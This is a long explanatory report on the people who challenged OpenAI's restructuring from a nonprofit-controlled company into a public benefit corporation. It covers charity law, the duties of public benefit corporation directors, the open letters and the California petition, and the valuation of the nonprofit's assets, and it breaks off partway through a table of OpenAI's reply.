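# The people who challenged OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, and what they achieved

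## OpenAI's charity, its plan to restructure and the people who objected

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still chooses the directors of the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control and turn the business into a more conventional company with ordinary shares. Objections came from former employees, law professors, California nonprofits, advocacy groups and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Most of them took their objections to the two attorneys general who supervise OpenAI as a charity, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed it on 28 October 2025, on conditions it agreed with both attorneys general.

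The objectors never formed a single campaign, and a result that satisfied some of them could give others nothing they had asked for. Their differences go back to how the charity came to have a business.

### How a charity came to own an AI company

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Musk in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first, and suggested that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring, reprints the email. That December the two men became co-chairs of a new charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit). In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and reported $1 billion in commitments from donors. The nonprofit received much less than that; OpenAI (2024) later counted $137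 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts.

The founders gave the nonprofit a fairly modest purpose in its certificate of incorporation. It would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and would seek to open-source the results "when applicable". They also declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. A coalition of California groups put that phrase near the center of the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). In April 2020 OpenAI filed amended articles with the now widely quoted purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The amended articles dropped the open-source promise, and the coalition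 regards its removal as a violation in itself. *Not for Private Gain* relies on the newer wording.

By 2019 donations no longer covered OpenAI's computing costs. OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion and wanted investors, so OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on the company's profits but no power to run it. The nonprofit managed the company through an entity it wholly owned. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their original stake, and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their money as a result.

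The cap on returns was generous. Rose Chan Loui, who directed the center for philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, calculated in a late-2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organization, that with a cap of 100 times the investment, Microsoft could receive $1 trillion on a $10 billion investment before the nonprofit received any excess. However, OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected lower caps in later rounds.

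Altman presented the arrangement to Congress in May 2023 as a reason to trust the company. Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, listed these safeguards:

- The nonprofit is the principal entity and fully controls the for-profit business.
- Each director must serve the mission, and the nonprofit's principal beneficiary is "humanity, not OpenAI investors".
- Most directors are independent, and independent directors hold no equity in OpenAI.
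- Binding caps limit the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit keeps the rest.
- The nonprofit governs AGI technology, if OpenAI creates it.

Six months later the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, employees threatened a mass resignation, and within days Altman was back and several of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The exact reasons for the dismissal remained unclear. The board had full legal power over its chief executive but could not keep him out, which is why several of the challengers came to doubt that legal control was enough.

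### What a charity's directors owe, and who can hold them to it

Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duty to its purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the leading Delaware case, the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Directors have no power to take an action that clearly threatens that purpose, and approval by directors with no personal interest in the action does not make it binding. California's courts similarly treat a charity's assets as if a donor had given them in trust for the stated purpose, so directors may not use them for another cause, however deserving.

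A charity can own a business, and many do. Problems arise when their interests conflict. Jill Horwitz, then a professor of law and medicine at UCLA, told the Associated Press that the charitable purpose must always come first (Beaty, 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*). Horwitz said that first the board, then regulators and courts, must ensure that it does.

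The regulators matter so much because the people a charity serves usually cannot sue it. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity, and usually no one person has a distinct enough stake to have standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court). States instead give their attorneys general the job of overseeing charities. Delaware supervises OpenAI because the nonprofit incorporated there, and California does because the nonprofit has its headquarters and assets there. According to Chan Loui, Delaware looks mainly at governance and California at whether the charitable assets stay protected.

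OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which despite the name is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate. Their decision meets this duty if they are informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. They owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so before any stock-market listing, a suit would require roughly $10 billion of stock. The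 nonprofit's holding is large enough for it to sue.

Both sides have described PBCs loosely. *Not for Private Gain* ends by saying the proposed PBC would have "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns", which is stronger than both the statute and the letter's own earlier account of it. A later Delaware ruling also points against that description. In July 2026 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the court could not judge a PBC's directors by the *Revlon* standard, which requires directors selling control of a company to seek the best price, because the statute tells them to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", but omits that directors may weigh the mission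 against shareholders' financial interests and favor the shareholders. A PBC's directors may put the mission first, whereas a charity's directors must, and an attorney general can take them to court if they don't.

### Three versions of the plan

By late 2024 OpenAI's investors were asking for ordinary shares. They had just put in $6.6 billion on terms that, according to Chan Loui, required OpenAI to restructure within two years or return the money. In its December proposal, OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had ever imagined and that investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also said the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the work, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the business. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would hire a staff and run charitable programs in fields such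 as health care, education and science.

OpenAI replaced that proposal just over four months later, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced the completed restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone*.

| Date | Version | The nonprofit's place |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | A PBC would run and control the business | Loses control, receives shares |
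| 5 May 2025 | The business becomes a PBC, and ordinary stock replaces the profit caps | Keeps some control, becomes a large shareholder |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes the recapitalization and creates OpenAI Group PBC | Renamed the OpenAI Foundation; appoints the PBC's directors and holds 26% |

OpenAI disputes the common description of the restructuring as a charity becoming a company. Days after the May announcement, Altman told a Senate hearing, "We never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything", according to a transcript from Senator Blunt Rochester's office, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*. This is correct in that the nonprofit survives in every version. But the December text has the PBC "run and control" the operations, which was the objectors' main complaint. "Control" also means something different in the later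 versions. From 2019 the nonprofit managed the business outright, but since October 2025 its main power has been to appoint and replace the company's directors.

### The challengers and the remedies they sought

*Not for Private Gain* urged both attorneys general in April 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer wrote most of it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* describes their backgrounds as of that month. Hedley, a lawyer, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and had recently left an AI policy job at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making adviser. Gandhi was political director of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Whitmer was founder and president of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The other signatories included Nathan Calvin of Encode, nine former OpenAI employees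 besides Hedley, and three Nobel laureates, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Vivian Dong, of Whitmer's organization, has also worked toward this goal.

They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring as planned and keep the business under a legally enforceable duty to the mission. They did not trust the existing board to manage this unaided. They wrote that the board needed a majority with no personal interest in the company, as well as its own staff, budget and expertise. They also wanted any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure removed. They did not see money as a substitute for control, because a foundation with billions of dollars but no control over OpenAI could not steer how it builds AGI.

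Chan Loui had made much the same point in the interview months before. She said the nonprofit matters because it sits in the middle of the company doing the work, and that this position is "not a numerical amount". She and Horwitz were commentators more than campaigners. In a legal analysis of OpenAI's structure published in February 2024, they and Ellen Aprill called protecting the charitable interests "likely to be a heroic task". They accepted that nonprofits may own businesses, and Chan Loui agreed that OpenAI would probably have become irrelevant on donations alone.

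Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, campaigned alongside this camp. He focused on getting OpenAI to tell the public what it was giving up and on what terms.

Robert Weissman was the first to propose moving the nonprofit's assets to an independent charity. In January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI published any plan, he wrote to Bonta as president of the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen (2024). Weissman saw Altman's return as a sign that the business now controlled the charity. If an investigation confirmed this, he argued, Bonta should seek to dissolve the nonprofit and use the full value of its holdings to endow foundations for AI ethics and safety. His model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. The state made Blue Cross give more than $3.2 billion to health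 foundations.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California foundations, labor groups and nonprofits, drew on that precedent. The San Francisco Foundation, under its chief executive Fred Blackwell, and LatinoProsperity, under Orson Aguilar, led about 60 members in petitioning Bonta in April 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge*, 2025). Aguilar, who still headed LatinoProsperity, criticized OpenAI in *Fortune* in July 2026 with Catherine Bracy, founder and chief executive of TechEquity, another coalition member (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026).

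The petitioners wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and transfer them to a nonprofit with a genuinely independent board. They objected to the present board keeping control of the money, not to conversions in principle. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit", Blackwell said in a report excerpted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025). OpenAI's May 2025 decision to leave the nonprofit in control did little to satisfy them because it left the same people in charge. By that summer, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, the coalition was asking for an independent nonprofit that would hold the assets unrelated to OpenAI's commercial operations and have authority to monitor the company.

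Musk left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 and sued OpenAI in 2024 to block its move to a for-profit structure. He had given the charity tens of millions of dollars, which gave him a possible basis for standing to sue that the letter-writers lacked. But he also owned a competing AI company, xAI, and Bonta's office cited his personal and financial interests when it declined in April 2025 to let him sue in California's name. Some of the other challengers kept their distance from him. Hinton said he was glad of an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk". Others were willing to support Musk's legal argument without endorsing him personally. Also in April 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief (a submission from outsiders to the case) on his side.

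## Charitable purpose: whether the nonprofit could give up control

Whitmer made the legal case for nonprofit control in an amicus brief for Encode, which he filed in Musk's lawsuit on 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI published its plan. He, Hedley and Gandhi then developed the argument in their open letter, which they sent to the attorneys general on 17 April 2025. The letter became public on 23 April, when Goldman (2025) reported it in *Fortune*.

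The signatories include the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both Nobel laureates, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several law professors. The group objected to a charity handing control of AGI to a public benefit corporation. One signatory, Michael Dorff of UCLA, was not opposed to such corporations in general, since he has written a guide to becoming one.

### From the purpose to a breach of duty

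*Not for Private Gain* starts from the nonprofit's stated purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It argues that building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, not the purpose itself. The signatories quote OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". They also cite the Charter, under which OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. In its April 2025 countersuit against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that ensuring AGI benefits all of humanity had been its one mission since 2015, although its original articles worded the purpose differently. If the signatories are right, a change that helps OpenAI build AGI sooner doesn't automatically serve the charity.

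They argued next that control of OpenAI is the best tool the nonprofit could have. Whoever builds AGI decides how carefully to test it, when to release it and who benefits, and the nonprofit already controlled one of the leading companies trying to build it. OpenAI had also chosen this arrangement over becoming a PBC, which it now wanted to do. When someone asked Brockman in 2019 about that choice, he answered that OpenAI needed to write its own rules, including a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit.

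The signatories listed six safeguards, most from Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, and compared the existing structure with the December plan. Four signatories and Vivian Dong updated the comparison in May 2025, after OpenAI revised the plan.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
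| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the excess goes to the nonprofit | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| The stop-and-assist commitment applies | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

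The stop-and-assist commitment is the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Two of the six entries for the December plan are simply "no". The other four are based on press reports, legal defaults or OpenAI's silence, so the letter was partly a demand for information. The signatories gave the attorneys general 13 questions to ask, including who would own AGI and whether any director would receive shares in the new company.

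If control is the best tool, giving it up makes sense only if the proceeds could do more for the nonprofit's purpose. The signatories thought no sum could do that, because money could no longer buy the nonprofit comparable influence over AGI. OpenAI planned to spend the money on charitable programs in other fields anyway. The signatories compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 and moving on to other charitable work.

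They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The court found that even a premium for control would not compensate the trust for losing it. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California, but it suggests that a judge can treat control as having value to a charity beyond its price.

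OpenAI's plan set no price for the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would exchange its existing claim on profits for shares, so the signatories argued that it already had most of the wealth OpenAI advertised. It also didn't have to give up control to run charitable programs. It had made more than $10 million in grants in 2020 and about $2.6 million in 2023.

The signatories relied on the rule in *Oberly v. Kirby* against actions that pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals, and concluded that giving up control would be such an action. The rule doesn't settle whether a weaker role in a better-funded company would threaten the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI dropped the December plan before either attorney general ruled publicly on that question.

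### OpenAI's case for a simpler structure

OpenAI argued that a charity controlling a company that can't compete has little influence over AGI. In its countersuit, it said every significant competitor could offer conventional equity to attract investors with billions of dollars to commit and to hire and keep staff. If OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure, investors in its latest funding rounds could drop some commitments or take their money back with interest.

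The Charter offers some support for this position. According to one passage, which the signatories themselves quoted, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The signatories accepted that competitive strength can help the mission indirectly, but they regarded the structure's competitive disadvantages as deliberate. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI had promised to put humanity ahead of its investors, and it had benefited from its charitable status.

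They also thought the argument assumed that humanity would be better off if OpenAI, rather than a rival, built AGI. They disputed this, citing reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, failed to deliver computing power it had promised to a safety team, and pressed departing employees into agreements not to criticize it. They thought OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in its legal duty to humanity, and that the plan would remove that duty.

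Everything on this list happened while the nonprofit had full control, so perhaps control was not worth much. The signatories replied to this objection in a footnote, saying that when a company breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it. That is reasonable in law, but in practice it needs directors and attorneys general who will use their powers. The failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 had shown how hard this could be for directors.

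OpenAI also argued that it had to compete with China, warning the White House science office in a submission that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The signatories replied that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier. If the mission required an American company to be first, they said, a nonprofit could lend its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. They added that a company that answered to shareholders might even work against the national interest, citing the chipmaker Nvidia, which was lobbying for looser controls on exports to China.

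Their reply about investors was stronger. OpenAI's evidence of investor pressure concerned the profit caps and the unfamiliar kind of equity that came with them, and did not show why the nonprofit also had to lose control. OpenAI had said that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider investors' interests, but the signatories pointed out that the board could already consider them whenever this advanced the mission, though not at the mission's expense. OpenAI's revised plan in May supported their main point by removing the caps while keeping a form of nonprofit control.

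Court filings can't settle whether OpenAI would do more for humanity with more money and a weaker charity, or with the charity in full control but the company behind its rivals. That is a matter of judgment, and it depends on how much less capital OpenAI would have raised under the old structure and how much better than its rivals it would behave when developing the most advanced AI. The signatories asked the attorneys general to find out what alternatives the board had considered, because OpenAI had not explained this publicly.

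### What the promise of control had meant

Encode had already raised more concrete concerns about control in the brief attached to its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). The brief supported only the part of Musk's request that would have blocked the restructuring, and it identified two commitments that Encode thought would not survive the plan.

One of the promises at issue was "stop-and-assist," under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and help it in some circumstances. The challengers asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally do this. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute doesn't rule it out, since directors may favor the public benefit over profit, but no member of the public could make the directors keep the promise.

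The other power was more drastic. In text messages from October 2022, which OpenAI later published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode's lawyers argued that the nonprofit's board could not do this after the restructuring.

They also treated control itself as a priceless charitable asset. They reasoned that if money might lose its meaning after AGI, no payment could make up for losing control of the transition. OpenAI had warned its own investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. They acknowledged that their argument takes OpenAI's predictions at face value. Someone who expects AGI to be an ordinary, if very profitable, technology would think control has a price, and the question would be how much it is worth.

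Two days later, Encode (2024) issued a press release with statements of support from Hinton and Russell. Hinton objected that OpenAI had taken tax and other benefits as a nonprofit and now wanted to discard its promises because they had become inconvenient. Russell wrote that the board was giving up "its own reason for existing in the first place".

Twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a court brief that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). On 11 April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the court to admit the brief. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy. They said the mission had attracted them to OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).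 Lessig and five of the former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, also signed the open letter.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, was harsher in a separate declaration. He had come to believe that OpenAI used the Charter "to attract and retain idealistic talent while providing no real check" on its growth. This is good evidence that staff relied on the promise, but if the Charter never restrained OpenAI, the restructuring would take away less than Encode feared. Markov had interests on both sides, since he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but had much of his savings in OpenAI equity. He told Goldman that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

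OpenAI responded that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, was also a PBC. Neither point addressed the complaint that the nonprofit would survive but lose control. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no controlling charity to remove.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing Musk's case, had accepted Encode's brief but declined the one from the employees, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before her. She did not rule on whether the employees were right.

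### The reversal of 5 May 2025

Twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited the change to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general. Those talks were private, so the timing alone can't show how much the letter contributed.

OpenAI's new plan removed the profit caps. The company said the caps had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

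Investors took the change calmly. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had put $30 billion into OpenAI and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. Its finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. Perhaps, as the letter's signatories had suspected, investors had never needed the nonprofit to lose control. Or SoftBank may not have expected the new kind of control to get in its way.

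Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and Dorff wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, this time with Dong. In the letter, also published as *Not for Private Gain*, they called the revised plan a possible "step in the right direction" and said it showed that the board was open to outside concerns. Because OpenAI had published few details, they assessed what control the nonprofit would have under Delaware law if OpenAI added nothing to it, and found that this control would be much weaker than before.

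Their main concern was the duty of the people running the business. Under the capped-profit company's operating agreement, its duty to the mission and the Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. A PBC's directors have to balance the two unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. OpenAI had promised that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, but its directors could still weigh that mission against shareholders' returns. The five wrote that, in more than a decade of Delaware's PBC law, shareholders had not enforced a company's public benefit in any reported case.

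The nonprofit would also have less power. It would no longer manage the business. As a controlling shareholder, it could elect directors, perhaps remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as a merger. When the five wrote, press reports suggested that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could remove directors, although OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta on 15 May that it could.

This reduced the attorneys general's power, because they supervise the nonprofit's directors, not the PBC's. Under the old structure, their authority extended to almost any decision in the business, because the nonprofit had the power to make it. Once the nonprofit could only choose the PBC's directors, an attorney general could ask whether it had chosen them properly, but had no direct authority over a PBC board that put profit first, unless there was criminal activity.

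### Replacing a director who favors profit

In a footnote, the five considered what would happen if the nonprofit dismissed directors for favoring profit. To make their example concrete, suppose the PBC's board can either release a model now and win a large contract or delay it for more safety testing. The directors weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as the statute requires, and release the model. The nonprofit removes them and elects replacements.

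The new directors face the same facts and owe the same duty to balance, so they might have to make the same choice, even if they expect to lose their seats for it. The nonprofit can't solve this by instructing them to put the mission first, because its own directors' duty to the mission does not pass to the people it elects.

The example shows that the nonprofit could not compel a mission-first decision, but it overstates how strict the law is. The PBC statute gives wide discretion to an informed director with no personal interest in the decision, so a replacement director could usually delay the model lawfully, and the nonprofit could look for people inclined to do so. However, a director who leans toward profit has the same legal protection, and the nonprofit may learn of the decision only after the model is released.

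The five proposed a remedy that would still let OpenAI become a PBC. The PBC's certificate of incorporation would state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, with shareholders' interests second. OpenAI would have to make that duty enforceable in one of two ways. It could give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers it already had, including the power to fire executives and directors, and protect those powers from dilution. Or it could set up another form of oversight at least as independent and strong as that of the attorneys general. The October 2025 agreement included a mission-only duty, but limited it to decisions about safety and security.

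The request in the second letter was narrower than the one in April. The five prioritized an enforceable duty to the mission and left aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI, though they warned that giving these up could move extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors.

### Directors with interests of their own

Even a strong power to choose directors is useful only if the people who hold it use it well, and the board that proposed the restructuring would decide how to use the nonprofit's remaining powers. In June 2025 The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog group, published *The OpenAI Files*, a report that covered the directors' outside interests. It drew on more than 200 sources, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

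The two groups criticized OpenAI for counting directors as independent if they held no equity in it, even if they had invested in companies that stood to gain from partnerships with OpenAI. The groups wrote that much of Altman's fortune, which they put at $1.6 billion, was in such companies, including Retro Biosciences and Rewind AI. Altman had once said that he had no personal financial interest in OpenAI.

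OpenAI's 2019 rules had a similar gap. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, the rules barred directors with a financial stake in the capped-profit company from voting, but not directors with a large holding in one of OpenAI's business partners. The two groups found no announcement that any directors had recused themselves from the restructuring decision.

They described these as potential conflicts, and a director's outside investment doesn't prove that it influenced their vote. But the argument for letting the nonprofit accept a weaker role depended heavily on trusting its directors' judgment about the mission, and the public had no way to check which of them stood to gain. The question was still open a year later, in May 2026, when the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for OpenAI's policies for identifying and preventing conflicts of interest.

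## Charitable assets: what they were worth and who could sue over them

Under every version of the plan, the nonprofit would exchange its claim on OpenAI's profits for shares, and its directors had to decide how many shares were enough. One of those directors, Altman, also ran the company on the other side of the exchange.

### What the nonprofit owned

Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours in November 2024 that the nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors valued the business it controlled at about $156 billion. The nonprofit's main assets were that control, its own equity stake, and the right to all profit above the investors' caps.

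None of these assets had a market price. The right to excess profit was especially hard to value because it would pay nothing unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. The figures below are invented to show how that right worked.

**Illustration: one investor puts in $1 billion under a 100-fold cap**

| Total return on the investment | Investor's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share without the cap |
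|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $60 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $150 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion | $0 |

Someone who gives the $150 billion outcome a 1-in-50 chance, and expects less than $100 billion otherwise, would value the nonprofit's right at about $1 billion. At a 1-in-5 chance, it would be worth $10 billion. Removing the cap transfers that value to the investor, so the nonprofit needs extra shares to make up for it. The exchange may still be reasonable, since ordinary shares also have value if OpenAI does only moderately well. But directors should demand more shares for the nonprofit the more seriously they take OpenAI's own predictions about AGI.

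The actual caps were also uncertain. Chan Loui estimated that Microsoft could receive $1 trillion, assuming a cap of 100 times its investment. In their petition to Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation and its allies relied on press reports that the cap was apparently $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about seven times. If so, the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap was worth far more than the 100-fold figure suggests, because OpenAI would reach the cap much sooner.

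The nonprofit was also badly placed to bargain. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, pointed out that its board members were part-time volunteers with little or no staff of their own, and that investors and employees would keep any money the board failed to secure. Chan Loui later worried that a foundation paid in shares might not be able to sell them to make grants.

### Why a fair price was not enough

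A charity that gets full value for its assets still can't spend the money on whatever it likes. Chan Loui and Horwitz explain the rule in a February 2025 Bloomberg Law article, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. A charity that wants to redirect existing assets to a new purpose usually needs a court's approval, and the state attorney general takes part in the case. Under what lawyers call the cy pres doctrine, the court first asks whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the new purpose must be as close to the old one as possible.

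The two scholars thought OpenAI would probably fail at the first step. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. That left impracticability, a vague ground that courts rarely apply. OpenAI could point to its investors' demands, but the scholars, like the signatories of *Not for Private Gain*, held that winning the race to AGI was not the nonprofit's purpose.

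They also doubted that OpenAI would pass the second step, because the health and education programs in the December plan had little to do with AGI.

OpenAI seemed to hold that the restructuring would change only the nonprofit's activities, not its purpose, since the grants would still benefit humanity. Chan Loui answered in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that this argument might work for a charity with a general purpose, but that this nonprofit's purpose was tied to controlling how OpenAI developed AI. Her argument is strong against grants unrelated to AI but weaker on control, which isn't in the purpose clause. The clause lets the nonprofit fund AI research and support work on safety policy, and a foundation could do both without owning a company.

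Chan Loui and Horwitz accepted that the nonprofit could stop being the parent company if it received fair market value, including compensation for losing control, and had enough ready cash to operate. More than half of its directors would also need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work would have to include monitoring AI companies, including OpenAI, and reporting on what they did.

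### Musk's bid of $97.4 billion

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake. Press reports had suggested that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit $30 billion to $40 billion. In a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui said the offer set a kind of floor. The board had announced that it would give up its interest for compensation, so it now had to consider unsolicited bids and would have to justify choosing a much smaller sum to the attorneys general. Altman had already posted "no thank you", but Chan Loui noted that the decision was not his.

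Musk's bid was about 62% of the $157 billion valuation investors had given OpenAI the previous October. But by then SoftBank was discussing an investment at a $260 billion valuation, and the bid was only about 37% of that. Chan Loui wasn't sure the bid was high enough.

The board could still refuse, because a charity's directors don't have to take the highest price. They could ask whether Musk had the money, whether competition law would let the owner of xAI buy a rival, and how a sale to him would affect the mission. Musk had said that the nonprofit would return to its original purpose, which made it more awkward to refuse him on that last ground.

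OpenAI called Musk's bid a sham and cited a report that his lawyers had offered to withdraw it if OpenAI dropped its for-profit plan. A competitor may also pay extra to hurt a rival, so the offer is a poor measure of what the stake was worth to anyone else. Still, it made a valuation of $30 billion or $40 billion much harder to defend. The nonprofit eventually received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, though OpenAI's valuation had risen a good deal by then.

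### The EyesOnOpenAI petition

The coalition filed its petition with Bonta on 9 April 2025 and used Musk's bid as a minimum price. The signatories included large foundations such as the California Endowment and the James Irvine Foundation, unions representing Teamsters, grocery workers and home-care workers, and civic groups such as Color of Change and PICO California. Few worked mainly on AI. They joined because of the money at stake, and because several knew from experience what California had done with such money before.

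The petitioners accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets over several years. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit company. By then the nonprofit's researchers had built OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit for testing learning algorithms, and GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Donations had paid for the early work, so the petitioners regarded the results as charitable property too. They conceded that the transfer was technically acceptable, but only because the nonprofit controlled the company that received the assets.

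So their case depended on whether that control was real. The petitioners argued that Altman's return in November 2023 proved it wasn't, because people with a financial stake in the company had overturned the board's decision. The December plan would end even formal control. They also argued that OpenAI was breaking federal tax law, which bars a charity's earnings from enriching private parties. According to the press reports they cited, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that, while the nonprofit would receive 2% until Microsoft reached its cap.

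Like Weissman, they took California's handling of health-care conversions in the 1990s as their model. One signatory, Richard Tate, ran the California Wellness Foundation, which began with the charitable assets of the insurer HealthNet. Tate said in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that Bonta had a similar opportunity.

The petitioners asked Bonta to trace everything the nonprofit had received and developed, using forensic accountants if necessary. They then wanted him to sue, value the assets, including the right of control, at no less than $97.4 billion, and move them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. Their press release described "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets, but that was the value of the whole company, including the investors' share.

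The petition allowed the money to go to "new or existing" charities, so organizations like the signatories' own might have received some of it. But they would have had to spend it on making AGI safe and beneficial, because the cy pres rule that Chan Loui and Horwitz applied to OpenAI's plan would also apply to any new owner. The rule was easier to satisfy in the health precedent, because money from health insurers could go to health foundations with nearly the same purpose.

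### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May, ten days after the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The table summarizes their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

| The petitioners' claim | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| The restructuring ends nonprofit control | The nonprofit alone will appoint the PBC's directors, can remove them at any time for any reason, and must consent to a sale or a change of mission |
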